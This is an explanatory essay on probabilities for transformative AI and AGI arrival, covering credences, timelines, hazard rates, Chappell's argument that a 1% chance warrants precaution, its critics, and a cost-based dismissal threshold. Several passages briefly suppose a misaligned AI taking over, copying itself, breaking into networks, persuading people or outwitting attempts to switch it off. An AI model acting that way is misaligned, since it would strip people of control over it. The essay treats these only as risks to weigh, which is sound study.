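# Probabilities of transformative technology in the coming decades, and how they bear on AI risk

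## What is being forecast, and what a probability of it means

Forecasts of transformative technology are estimates of whether and when some invention will change human life about as much as farming or industry did. Most of the current debate is about artificial intelligence. Researchers, company heads and amateur forecasters publish dates and probabilities for the arrival of advanced AI. People who argue about AI risk use those estimates, some to urge preparation for a catastrophe and others to say that preparation can wait.

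A recurring practical question in the debate is whether someone who doubts that advanced AI is near must still take its risks seriously and, if not, how strong that doubt has to be.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars (quoted in Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). He allowed that such AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but thought it too distant for anyone to know how to work on it productively. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, complains that people who confidently dismiss AI risk usually leave their reasons unclear. They may think the risk is negligible, which is a claim about the world, or that people should ignore it even if it isn't negligible, which is a claim about how to decide. Ng's remark has some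 of both, and separating them requires a definite event and a probability for it.

### The event

Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a "transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half its wages. Or it could be an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself. In a separate note, Open Philanthropy stressed that it meant a larger change than people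 usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

As the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry notes, this term defines AI by its effects, whereas related terms define it by its capabilities. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, and *superintelligence* is AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all of it. Karnofsky wanted the looser term because a system could transform the world through a few fields, such as science, while lacking many human abilities.

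Definitions of AGI vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, collects several. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". Another definition compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, a scale on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Surveys of researchers usually ask about *high-level machine intelligence* instead. The RAND review uses this term in one place for AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, and in another for machines that outperform humans at every task, which is far harder to achieve.

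None of these thresholds is sharp. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares them to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan for being inside the cloud or above it, even though they could not name the moment they entered it. In March 2026, Ord thought it was already debatable whether AI had reached AGI.

Because the thresholds differ, one person can consistently give different dates for them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI early, publishes estimates for several levels of it. One level is the "Automated Coder", reached when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for this level from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the same forecasters' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their timelines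 slightly again. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's median is 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such an AI could almost certainly do the Automated Coder's work, so its date should be no earlier. Pettigrew (2020), in *The Dutch Book Arguments*, gives the example that nobody should be more confident of sea levels rising by over two metres than of their rising by over one, since they cannot rise by two metres without first rising by one.

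Forecasters also differ in which stage of a technology they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the delays may be shorter for AI.

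### A probability for something that happens once

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a doubter at the end of 2026 might give transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving in the next ten years and an 8% chance of arriving in the ten years after that.

One long-standing answer uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a version from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in which your credence in an event is the price at which you would as readily buy as sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The doubter values a one-dollar ticket on the first decade at 2 cents and a ticket on the second at 8 cents. Her prices also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose she priced a ticket on arrival at any time in the twenty years at 7 cents. Someone could buy that ticket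 from her, sell her the two single-decade tickets for 10 cents, and keep 3 cents whatever happened, because the payouts would cancel. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. She can avoid one only if her prices obey the laws of probability, which means pricing the twenty-year ticket at 10 cents, the sum of the other two.

Real bets are a poor way to measure the probabilities people assign to world-changing events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999. He stood to win a million pounds, but he could not have spent it if he had won. A bet on transformative AI has a milder form of the same problem, since a dollar may be worth much more or much less in a world where the bet pays off. The usual fix is to ask what price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not she ever makes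 it.

Some thinkers deny that the arrival of transformative AI can have a probability at all. On the frequency view, a probability is a proportion within a series of similar cases, and transformative AI can arrive for the first time only once. Richard von Mises, who gave this view its strictest form, held that the "probability of death" of a single person means nothing. But he defined probability over infinite series, so by his standard the phrase means nothing for a million people either. One can accept his point about frequencies and still use credences, which describe how confident someone is and how she would act. Frank Ramsey, the other founder of the betting account, observed that every decision is in a sense a bet, which would include a ministry's decision not to prepare for transformative AI.

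A forecaster can also decline to give a single figure. The most she would pay for a ticket may be less than the least she would sell it for, and the gap reflects how imprecise her credence is. Karnofsky gave a similar kind of forecast in 2016. He held with moderate confidence that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was at least 10%, and with high confidence that it was at least 1%. People who distrust exact forecasts may find a minimum probability like this easier to accept than a date.

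Yarrow Bouchard, in a comment on Chappell's essay, objects that a 2% chance of AGI or superintelligence within a decade is unfalsifiable. If neither arrives, someone who said 2% can claim to have been right, and so can people who said 20%, 60% or 1 in 50,000. No single outcome would refute any of these forecasts, but it would support some more than others. A decade without either had a probability of 98% according to the forecaster who said 2%, and only 40% according to the one who said 60%, so it would favour the first forecast by a factor of almost two and a half. Arrival would favour 2% over 1 in 50,000 by a factor of a thousand. Bouchard's complaint is stronger when applied to disagreements among doubters. Both 2% and 1 in 50,000 make it nearly certain that neither will arrive, so a decade without them would do almost nothing to show which estimate was better, and doubters who disagree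 by that much have to argue from other evidence.

A forecaster can be tested only on a long record of forecasts. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% will happen. If the doubter made fifty separate claims at 2% each, about one should come true, and ten would discredit her. Calibration is only part of accuracy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* points out, citing the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose it rains on three days in ten. A forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. Her colleague gives 80% on every wet day and 10% on every dry day. He is worse calibrated, but his forecasts are more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

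### A timeline is a distribution

In this field, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when a specified level of AI arrives. The invented doubter's timeline might look like this:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end | Chance in the period if not before | The same, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 2% | 2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 2037–2046 | 8% | 10% | 8.2% | 0.8% |
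| 2047–2056 | 20% | 30% | 22.2% | 2.5% |
| 2057–2066 | 15% | 45% | 21.4% | 2.4% |
| 2067–2076 | 10% | 55% | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| Later or never | 45% | | | |

The *mode* is the single most likely period, here 2047–2056, though the forecaster gives only a 30% chance of arrival by the end of that decade. The *median* is the date by which arrival is as likely as not, around the end of 2071 if the chance spreads evenly within each decade. Asked when AI will transform the world, she could truthfully answer "around 2050", based on the mode, or "around 2070", based on the median.

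An *80% interval* leaves out the earliest tenth of the probability and the latest tenth. Her interval starts at the end of 2046 and has no end date, because 45% of her probability lies in the *tail* beyond 2076, which includes the possibility that transformative AI never comes. Arguments about risk depend more on the early end. Although her median is 45 years away, she gives a one in ten chance that transformative AI arrives within the next twenty years.

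Published timelines tend to be lopsided in the same way. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at the level of top experts peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord thinks naming a single year misleads almost everyone, because people hear "4 years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years". He objects equally to officials who treat a wide distribution as permission to choose the date that suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot justify planning as if it won't erupt just because the experts find that outcome credible too.

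The last two columns of the table give the *hazard rate*, the chance that an event happens in a given period, usually a year, if it has not happened before. It equals the chance of arrival in the period divided by the chance of no earlier arrival. For 2057–2066 that is 15 divided by 70, or 21.4%, equivalent to a steady 2.4% a year. The plain probability drops by a quarter between the third decade and the fourth, from 20% to 15%, while the hazard rate hardly changes. Most of the drop occurs because AI is more likely to have arrived already by the start of the fourth decade. The doubter should also use the hazard rate to update her forecast as time passes. If 2046 ends without transformative AI and she has learned nothing else relevant, her probability of arrival in the following decade rises from 20% to 22.2%.

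People who disagree about the next ten years are often disagreeing about the shape of this rate. In the discussion under Chappell's essay, an AI researcher posting as fergusq starts from a chance well below 1% for superintelligence in any given decade and finds nothing in current systems to raise it. Chappell would raise it in decades of surprising progress, such as this one, and lower it for the centuries after. Another commenter, David Mathers, shares out a 25% chance of AGI over a hundred years equally and gets 2.5% per decade. Cutting the coming decade's share fivefold still leaves 0.5%, which he thinks worth worrying about. (Equal shares are not quite a constant hazard rate. That would be about 2.8% per decade.)

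### Powerful actors, and two factors of risk

These dates matter because of the worry that AI could create a *powerful actor*, meaning an AI system, or a person, company or state commanding one, that is strong enough to override everyone else. The AI might act on goals of its own. Ord has this in mind when he sets his threshold for transformative AI partly at the point where AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, that is, if its goals were not the ones its makers intended. Or the AI might do what its owner wants, and the danger would come from the owner. Karnofsky allows for this by including surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government that could watch every citizen and field an army without soldiers could become a powerful actor without an AI that has its own goals, and perhaps without AGI. Sarma and colleagues add that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology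 or persuasion may come before AGI on any definition. Doubt about AGI is therefore weaker evidence against powerful actors than it first appears.

Arrival is still not harm. The chance that a technology arrives by a given date and brings catastrophe is a product:

P(arrival and catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe | arrival)

The first factor is the *arrival credence*, and the second, the probability of catastrophe given arrival, is the *conditional risk*. Both must refer to the same technology and the same period. If the doubter, who gives arrival by 2046 a 10% probability, puts the conditional risk at 5%, the product is 0.5%. Someone who puts the arrival credence for the same date at 50% and the conditional risk at 1% gets the same product, despite disagreeing with her about both factors.

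The formula also shows what a very low estimate assumes. Vasco Grilo, replying to Chappell, guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million. Anyone who accepts both that figure and the doubter's 2% for the coming decade must think that transformative AI, if it arrived in that time, would have at most a one in 200,000 chance of causing extinction within the decade. Her doubt about the date reduces the risk by a factor of 50, and the rest of the reduction must come from confidence that the arrival would be safe.

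## The argument that a small probability is enough

The doubter in the table above gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. In ordinary speech she would say that it isn't coming in the next ten years. Chappell argues that someone in her position should still take AI risk seriously. He writes about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than transformative AI, so her figure for it would be somewhat below 2%, but he asks for only 1%. His premises are these:

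1. Superintelligence is just a matter of time. Nothing in principle prevents it, and nobody should assume that politics or society will. Nor can anyone be confident that it is more than a decade away. Reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, there is a serious worry that people will gradually lose power over their own affairs.
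4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction. Such risks call for urgent research and for spending on precautions.

Chappell adds that a risk is credible and near-term in this sense if there is even a 1% chance that people will develop a technology within a decade that they can't be confident of surviving. He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures.

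Of the argument's premises, the claim that superintelligence is a matter of time matters least. Someone who thinks superintelligence may well be impossible can still give it a 1% chance of arriving in the coming decade, while someone certain that it will arrive eventually may not expect it until the year 2500. The argument depends much more on the 1% and on the phrase "can't be confident", which has no number attached. One person might put the risk of catastrophe if it arrives at 30% and another at 3%, and neither would claim to be confident of surviving. With a 1% chance of arrival, the chance of arrival followed by catastrophe is 0.3% for the first person and 0.03% for the second.

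In an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell compares global risks of this size with the risk from a nuclear power station. He trusts that any given reactor has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing catastrophically in his lifetime, but if he lived nearby he would still want it to have safety engineers. He won't go much lower for global catastrophes because he doesn't know the best way to estimate their probability. The estimate could be based on humanity's long record of survival, the opinions of specialists, or the arguments about each danger. Some of these methods give disturbingly high answers, which he gives some weight because he can't rule them out. He arrives at roughly 1% for an existential catastrophe of any kind this century, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's potential. He admits that his numbers are "basically made-up".

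Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, states the general principle that a small chance of a very large harm still matters. If a danger would kill a million people, someone who is 99% sure it isn't real still faces an expected loss of ten thousand lives. Raising her confidence from 90% to 99% reduces the expected loss but does not make it small. Chappell makes an exception for cases where equally large stakes on the other side may cancel the first, and he accepts that some claims deserve a vanishingly low probability.

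### Three kinds of dismissal

Chappell distinguishes two kinds of dismissal, *empirical* (the risk is negligible) and *decision-theoretic* (people may ignore it anyway, for example because they may ignore any danger that is improbable enough). A third kind, *practical* dismissal, accepts that the risk is real and matters but denies that anyone can do anything useful about it now. Ng's remark about Mars was partly of this kind, since he said he wouldn't know how to work on the problem productively.

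Someone could accept Chappell's premises and still dismiss his conclusion on practical grounds, because he recommends research and precautions without arguing that they would reduce the danger. The replies to his essay are mostly empirical or practical. None of the critics who replied said that a 1% chance of extinction within a decade would be too small to bother with.

### Is the chance as high as 1%?

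The most persistent critic in the discussion under the essay is fergusq, who starts from a chance well below 1% per decade and denies that recent progress should raise it. Fergusq argues that neural networks, their training methods and the concept of a language model are all old, that the only major innovation of the past decade was the transformer, a network design from 2017, and that almost everything else came from more data and larger models. Fergusq also thinks AGI would need to assess which skills it is missing and learn them efficiently, which language models can't do. Fergusq therefore sees progress in language models as no evidence that AGI is close, because they don't lead to it.

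The same critic points out that people have been impressed by early progress before. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea wrote about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and Lovelace warned against "exaggerated ideas" of its powers. Engineers did not complete ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital computer, until 1945.

Chappell replies that this history is compatible with his claim. Lovelace could have thought her decade more likely than most to bring further rapid progress while being about 99% sure that the field would soon hit an obstacle. He also asks his critics to imagine a list, drawn up at the end of history, of the fifty or a hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He finds it incredible that the present would be missing from it. That makes the present more likely than an average decade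 to lead to superintelligence, though it doesn't show how much more likely.

By this point fergusq had conceded that Lovelace should have allowed a credible chance of rapid progress, and said that the dispute comes down to whether current technology is relevant to superintelligence at all. Mathers asked how anyone could be nearly certain about that. Some invented numbers show why it matters. Suppose someone is 95% sure that current methods are irrelevant, and gives superintelligence a 0.1% chance in the next decade if they are. If they are relevant after all, she thinks the chance is 20%. Her overall probability is

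0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%,

and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong about the methods. If she were 99% sure, the total would be about 0.3%. To get far below 1% she must be almost certain about a technical question on which researchers disagree, or believe that even the right methods would take much longer than a decade. Mathers admits that he couldn't prove otherwise to someone who expects a long road. His impression is that AGI is not more than twenty jumps away, each about as large as the recent ones, but when he looks for evidence of this he comes up short.

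The case for near-certainty looks weaker now than when fergusq made it in January 2026. Two months later, Ord thought it debatable whether AI had already reached AGI. If that is debatable, it is hard to maintain that current methods are almost certainly irrelevant.

Another of fergusq's objections is that superintelligence would be the most extreme progress imaginable, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky partly agreed in 2016. He thought forecasts of transformative AI face "a reasonably high burden of argumentation", but not an overwhelming one, because two transitions of that size have happened in the last 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. Mathers adds that AGI would break no known law of physics, and that technology can change a great deal in a few decades, as aviation did between 1900 and 1960.

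The burden of proof also depends on the claim. Chappell stresses the difference between predicting superintelligence and giving it a chance above 1%. A person who starts at 0.1% can reach 1% with evidence that is about ten times more likely if superintelligence is near than if it isn't. To reach 50% from the same starting point, she needs evidence that is about a thousand times more likely.

Some of the evidence offered is that well-informed people take the possibility seriously. Mathers cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and reports that even well-known sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus have suggested ten or twenty years. In reply, fergusq wants to hear these people's arguments and gives no weight to their reputations, adding that AI companies would say AGI was close whatever they believed, because their funding depends on it. Bouchard thinks deference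 is right for climate science, which has an established expert community, but not for a probability that no outcome could refute. Bouchard also notes that far more professors believe in Hinduism than in near-term AGI, and that the stakes there are also large, and asks whether everyone should therefore give Hinduism a probability of more than 1%.

Mathers answers that supernatural claims conflict with a scientific view of the world and AGI doesn't. He agrees that it is hard to say how much deference AI forecasters have earned, but his argument needs very little. He thinks AGI probably won't arrive within ten years, and cites the experts only to argue against a probability far below 1%. His other argument, that investors would not put such sums into a one in a thousand chance, is weaker. He says he doesn't think investors' returns depend on reaching AGI, so their money may show only that they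 expect profitable products. If AI is a financial bubble, as fergusq suspects, their money may not show even that.

Mathers's calculation uses no expert opinion. It spreads a 25% chance over a century and cuts the coming decade's share to 0.5%, which is half the probability Chappell asks for over five years. Mathers concedes that 25% may be far too high, and the same steps give 0.1% if the starting figure is 5%.

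The philosopher David Thorstad raised a more general objection shortly before Chappell published this argument. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) objects that Chappell and others respond to a demand for evidence by assigning the disputed claim a modest probability, such as 1%, and then saying that this is enough. Anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes. Thorstad's example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most such claims exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities, and a claim needs evidence to be an exception. He also warns against using the same move repeatedly. Someone who responds to two doubts in turn by retreating to a 1% chance has reduced the value of what she is defending by a factor of ten thousand.

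Thorstad's main target was the "time of perils", the hypothesis that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there for perhaps a million years. Chappell replied that he had used the 1% to illustrate how expected value works, and that the carols are far less credible than the hypothesis. The arrival of superintelligence within a decade doesn't belong with the carols, because it is a simpler claim than the time of perils and large companies are trying to bring it about. But Thorstad's complaint does apply to the wording of Chappell's premise, because "reasonable uncertainty" is not evidence. The 1% needs the support that Chappell gave only in the discussion afterwards, where he cited surprising recent progress and specialists who take the possibility seriously.

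Karnofsky had tried to avoid this weakness ten years earlier. He predicted that the most thorough investigation possible would put the probability of transformative AI by May 2036 at no less than 10% (moderate confidence) and no less than 1% (high confidence). He rejected the argument that a probability is reasonably high because one can't prove that it is very low, and he described how he had investigated the question. Three AI researchers he knew well, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, had worked with others to list the main abilities that people had and AI lacked. The list was not clearly long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. A longer and more varied list would have lowered his estimate. To check that his 10% meant something, he named events to which he gave 5% or less, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within twenty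 years.

This supports a minimum probability better than general modesty does, but outsiders could not inspect most of it. Karnofsky relied on undocumented conversations, largely with friends, and said he didn't expect to convince readers who had not taken part in them.

### Doubts about the danger

Chappell's premise that humanity might not survive superintelligence is modest, since it doesn't imply that catastrophe is likely. Grilo still rejects it. He put the risk of human extinction over ten years at one in ten million, and says he knows of no quantitative empirical modelling that suggests a higher figure. But the lack of a model doesn't support one in ten million any more than it supports 1%. Grilo does favour some investigation and some precautions, but he objects to calling more of them urgent.

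Writers in the popular press are often confident because they think people will have many opportunities to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument from several writers. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Others have argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until machines ran the entire economy, or that people would notice an attack and switch the computers off.

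Swoboda and colleagues answer that most of these opportunities come too late. A superintelligence could copy itself to other machines, break into networks or persuade people to help it. Stopping it before it exists would require people to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and agree not to. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading laboratory took part. The point about timing is only partly convincing. A superintelligence could, almost by definition, outwit anyone who tried to switch it off, but it would not necessarily want to. The difficulty of agreeing in advance is a stronger reason for doubt, which is all that Chappell's premise requires.

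Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to turn that doubt into a number. They start with two claims, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either claim is false, and each way that could happen is a "survival story". Someone who thinks each story is improbable should be worried. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, points out that the method overestimates the danger if the list of stories is incomplete. For example, people might survive in a world with many superhuman AI systems, all slowly growing more powerful, which may not fit the list well.

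### Can anyone do anything about it?

Even if the risk is real, fergusq argues, AI safety is a poor use of effort. It isn't neglected, because AI companies, universities and some governments already work on it with large budgets. It also isn't tractable, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, and a government that doesn't know what to regulate could only ban AI research. These objections apply, fergusq says, even if there is a 1% chance of AGI within a decade.

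The claim about neglect would have been plainly false a few years earlier. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reported that two of the institutes working on the problem each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Today the claim is more plausible, but it bears on where the next donation should go, while Chappell's argument is only about whether society as a whole should spend anything on the risk. If governments and companies are right to take the risk seriously, they are already acting on his conclusion. Mathers makes the same distinction. He thinks society should spend something on the possibility of AGI within ten years, doesn't know whether charitable donors should, and gives his own money to animal welfare.

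The tractability objection is more serious, and Chappell left it unanswered, saying that he didn't know enough about safety research. But it depends partly on fergusq's earlier claim that current methods are irrelevant to AGI. If AGI needs entirely different methods, research on the safety of language models may well be wasted, but AGI is also unlikely to arrive soon. Chappell is worried about superintelligence arriving within ten years, and that would probably come from methods close to current ones. Safety research on current systems is therefore most likely to help in that case, though this doesn't show that it would help enough.

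The researcher Ben Garfinkel raised a broader form of this doubt in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk to effective altruists, who look for the most useful ways to use their money and careers. He accepted that AI would probably be among the most transformative technologies ever, but denied that this was enough reason for people who want to improve the far future to work on it. Electricity, steel and the steam engine transformed the world too, and it is hard to think of anything their early developers could have done that would have had a lasting and predictable good effect. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today would not have known what to do. Such a person needs *leverage*, a situation that could turn out either way and whose outcome will last.

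Garfinkel considered three ways AI might offer leverage. It might make a great war more likely, it might fix some political or technical arrangement in place for centuries, or an advanced system might cause a disastrous accident. He found all three plausible but thought none had been well argued in print. An audience member suggested that AI differs from steam because it solves problems by itself. Garfinkel agreed that people might eventually hand over so much responsibility to machines that they could not take it back. But he doubted that anyone today could do much to shape a handover that took a thousand years. This is a problem for Chappell's premise about gradual disempowerment, because the slower the process is, the weaker the case that research into it is urgent.

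The objection has less force against the rest of Chappell's argument. Garfinkel was asking how to do lasting good, and he doubted that even a medium-sized war would matter much by that standard. But someone who wants to survive the next few decades has reason to prevent an accident whether or not doing so affects the distant future. And if the accident would have killed everyone, preventing it also has a permanent effect.

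Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance, and did not intend his argument as a dismissal. He estimated that fewer than a hundred people in the field were then working on very long-term effects. He thought that no other cause offered a sure way to improve the far future either, and that AI was ahead of most because there were some plausible ways to help. He also rejected the excuse that AI is too far away, because he thought it would be hard to arrive at a probability below about 1% for something dramatic happening within thirty years. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours later introduced him on a podcast as a supporter of further growth in the field who thought that its classic arguments had received too little scrutiny.

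### What the conclusion permits

Chappell's argument mostly succeeds against its intended target, people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing. To answer it, they would have to argue that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive soon, that we can be confident of surviving it, or that research and precautions are useless. Saying only that superintelligence probably won't arrive soon is not enough.

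The argument gives little guidance on how much to do. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell thinks that spending 0.001% of the world's resources on existential risks of all kinds would be imprudently little and that spending 99.9% would be fanatical, which leaves open almost every level of spending in between. Critics often add that attention to AI catastrophe distracts from harm AI already does, such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that this happens. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues grant that there are some trade-offs, since cleaning biased material out of training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

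The argument doesn't favour any particular policy either. When asked in 2018 what governments should do, Garfinkel was reluctant to recommend anything more definite than building expertise and talking to industry. A bad precaution can also add to the danger, and Chappell's principle allows for opposing stakes of this kind. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early explanation by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) of why it chose this cause, warned that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. Publicity about the risks had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which could lead to premature or counterproductive regulation.

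Large commitments may need a larger probability. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky discussed the hypothesis that this century is the most important in history, on which his organisation was basing decisions about large amounts of money. He said that much of the case might still hold even if the hypothesis had only a 0.1% chance of being true, but he wasn't sure, and he said that his colleagues were relying on there being a good chance that it was true.

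## How sure one must be to set the concern aside

Karnofsky's doubt about whether 0.1% would be enough has no general answer. How small a probability can be and still justify action depends on what the action costs and what it achieves. Suppose a government is considering a programme of safety research and precautions that costs C. Let a be the arrival credence and d the conditional risk, so that a × d is the chance of arrival followed by catastrophe. Let r be the share of that chance the programme would remove, and L the loss if the catastrophe happened. The programme is worth its cost when

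a × d × r × L > C.

Dividing both sides by the last three factors on the left gives the lowest arrival credence at which the programme pays for itself. This is the *dismissal threshold*, below which it is reasonable to ignore the concern:

Dismissal threshold = C / (d × r × L).

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion, the conditional risk is 5%, and the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans. US agencies value a life at $10 million or more when they assess safety policies, according to the economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per life, the loss would be $3,300 trillion, more than a hundred times America's yearly output. The table gives the threshold for different guesses about how well the programme works.

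| Share of the risk that $10 billion removes | Dismissal threshold | Confidence in non-arrival that dismissal needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | over 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 6% | over 94% |
| 0.01% | 61% | over 39% |
| 0.001% | above 100% | none |

A doubter who gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 should support the $10 billion programme only if it removes more than about 0.3% of the risk. If it removes only 0.001%, it isn't worth the money even to someone certain that transformative AI will arrive by then.

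Tractability therefore matters as much as when AI arrives, though most of the public argument is about arrival. Making the programme ten times more effective affects the decision as much as making arrival ten times more likely. Two people who both put the chance of arrival at 2% can reasonably disagree about the programme, and someone who expects AI within five years can reasonably reject it if they think it would achieve little.

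The threshold depends on the programme, so no single level of doubt justifies dismissing AI risk altogether. A $10 million study that removed as much risk as the $10 billion programme would have a threshold a thousand times lower. A precaution that increased the risk would have no threshold, because r would be negative. The threshold depends just as much on the conditional risk. Grilo's estimate of one in ten million, combined with the doubter's 2%, implied a conditional risk of at most one in 200,000. At that level, even a programme that removed 1% of the risk would not be worth $10 billion, whenever AI arrived.

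### The length of the period

The doubter's credence in arrival should cover the period over which the programme would still do some good. If its results would be useful for twenty years, she should use her 10% for arrival by 2046 instead of her 2% for the first decade. But a longer period also gives her more time to start the programme. If starting in 2036 would do as much good as starting now, the chance of arrival after 2036 is a reason to plan the programme but not to fund it yet.

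Confidence is also harder to sustain over a long period than over a short one. Being 99% sure that transformative AI won't arrive within thirty years means accepting a hazard rate below about 0.034% a year, or roughly 1 in 3,000. A hazard rate of 1% a year sounds low, and a person who held it could announce every January that AI almost certainly wouldn't arrive that year. Over thirty years it compounds to

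1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

The doubter's hazard rate is only 0.2% a year in the first decade, but it rises later, so she gives a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2056.

### Why high confidence is hard to earn

People often call an event unlikely when they are much less than 99% sure that it won't happen. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wanted his colleagues to keep their research on uranium secret, in case a nuclear chain reaction proved possible and led to a bomb. By Szilard's account, another physicist, Isidor Rabi, took the idea to Enrico Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi objected that 10% wasn't remote if they might die of it, just as a 10% chance of dying wouldn't seem remote to a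 patient with pneumonia. In December 1942 Fermi produced the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago.

The outcome doesn't show that 10% was too low, since one in ten possibilities with that probability should come true, and people rarely retell stories about the other nine. But the story does show that calling a possibility "remote" does little to settle how to respond to it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could have agreed on the 10% and still disagreed about secrecy, which had a real downside for science.

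An estimate also has to allow for the chance that one's main opinion is wrong. For the person who was 95% sure that current methods are irrelevant to superintelligence, nearly all of her 1.1% estimate came from the 5% chance that they are relevant. Similarly, someone who gives 90% weight to a view that implies a 0.1% chance of transformative AI, and 10% to a rival view that implies 20%, ends up at about 2%. Lowering the 0.1% would barely change the total. To get below the 0.6% threshold in the first row of the table, she would have to cut the weight on the rival view to about 2.5%.

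A sceptic can answer that anyone can invent a rival view that assigns a high probability, which is close to Thorstad's complaint about Chappell's 1%. This is partly right, because a rival view deserves weight only if there is some evidence for it, or if people who know the subject hold it for reasons the sceptic can't refute. There are such people in the case of AI, so the sceptic has to explain why their view deserves less than 2.5% weight.

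The same problem affects formal calculations. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors have really estimated the probability given that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

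Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, so the reader's probability should be about a thousand times the report's.

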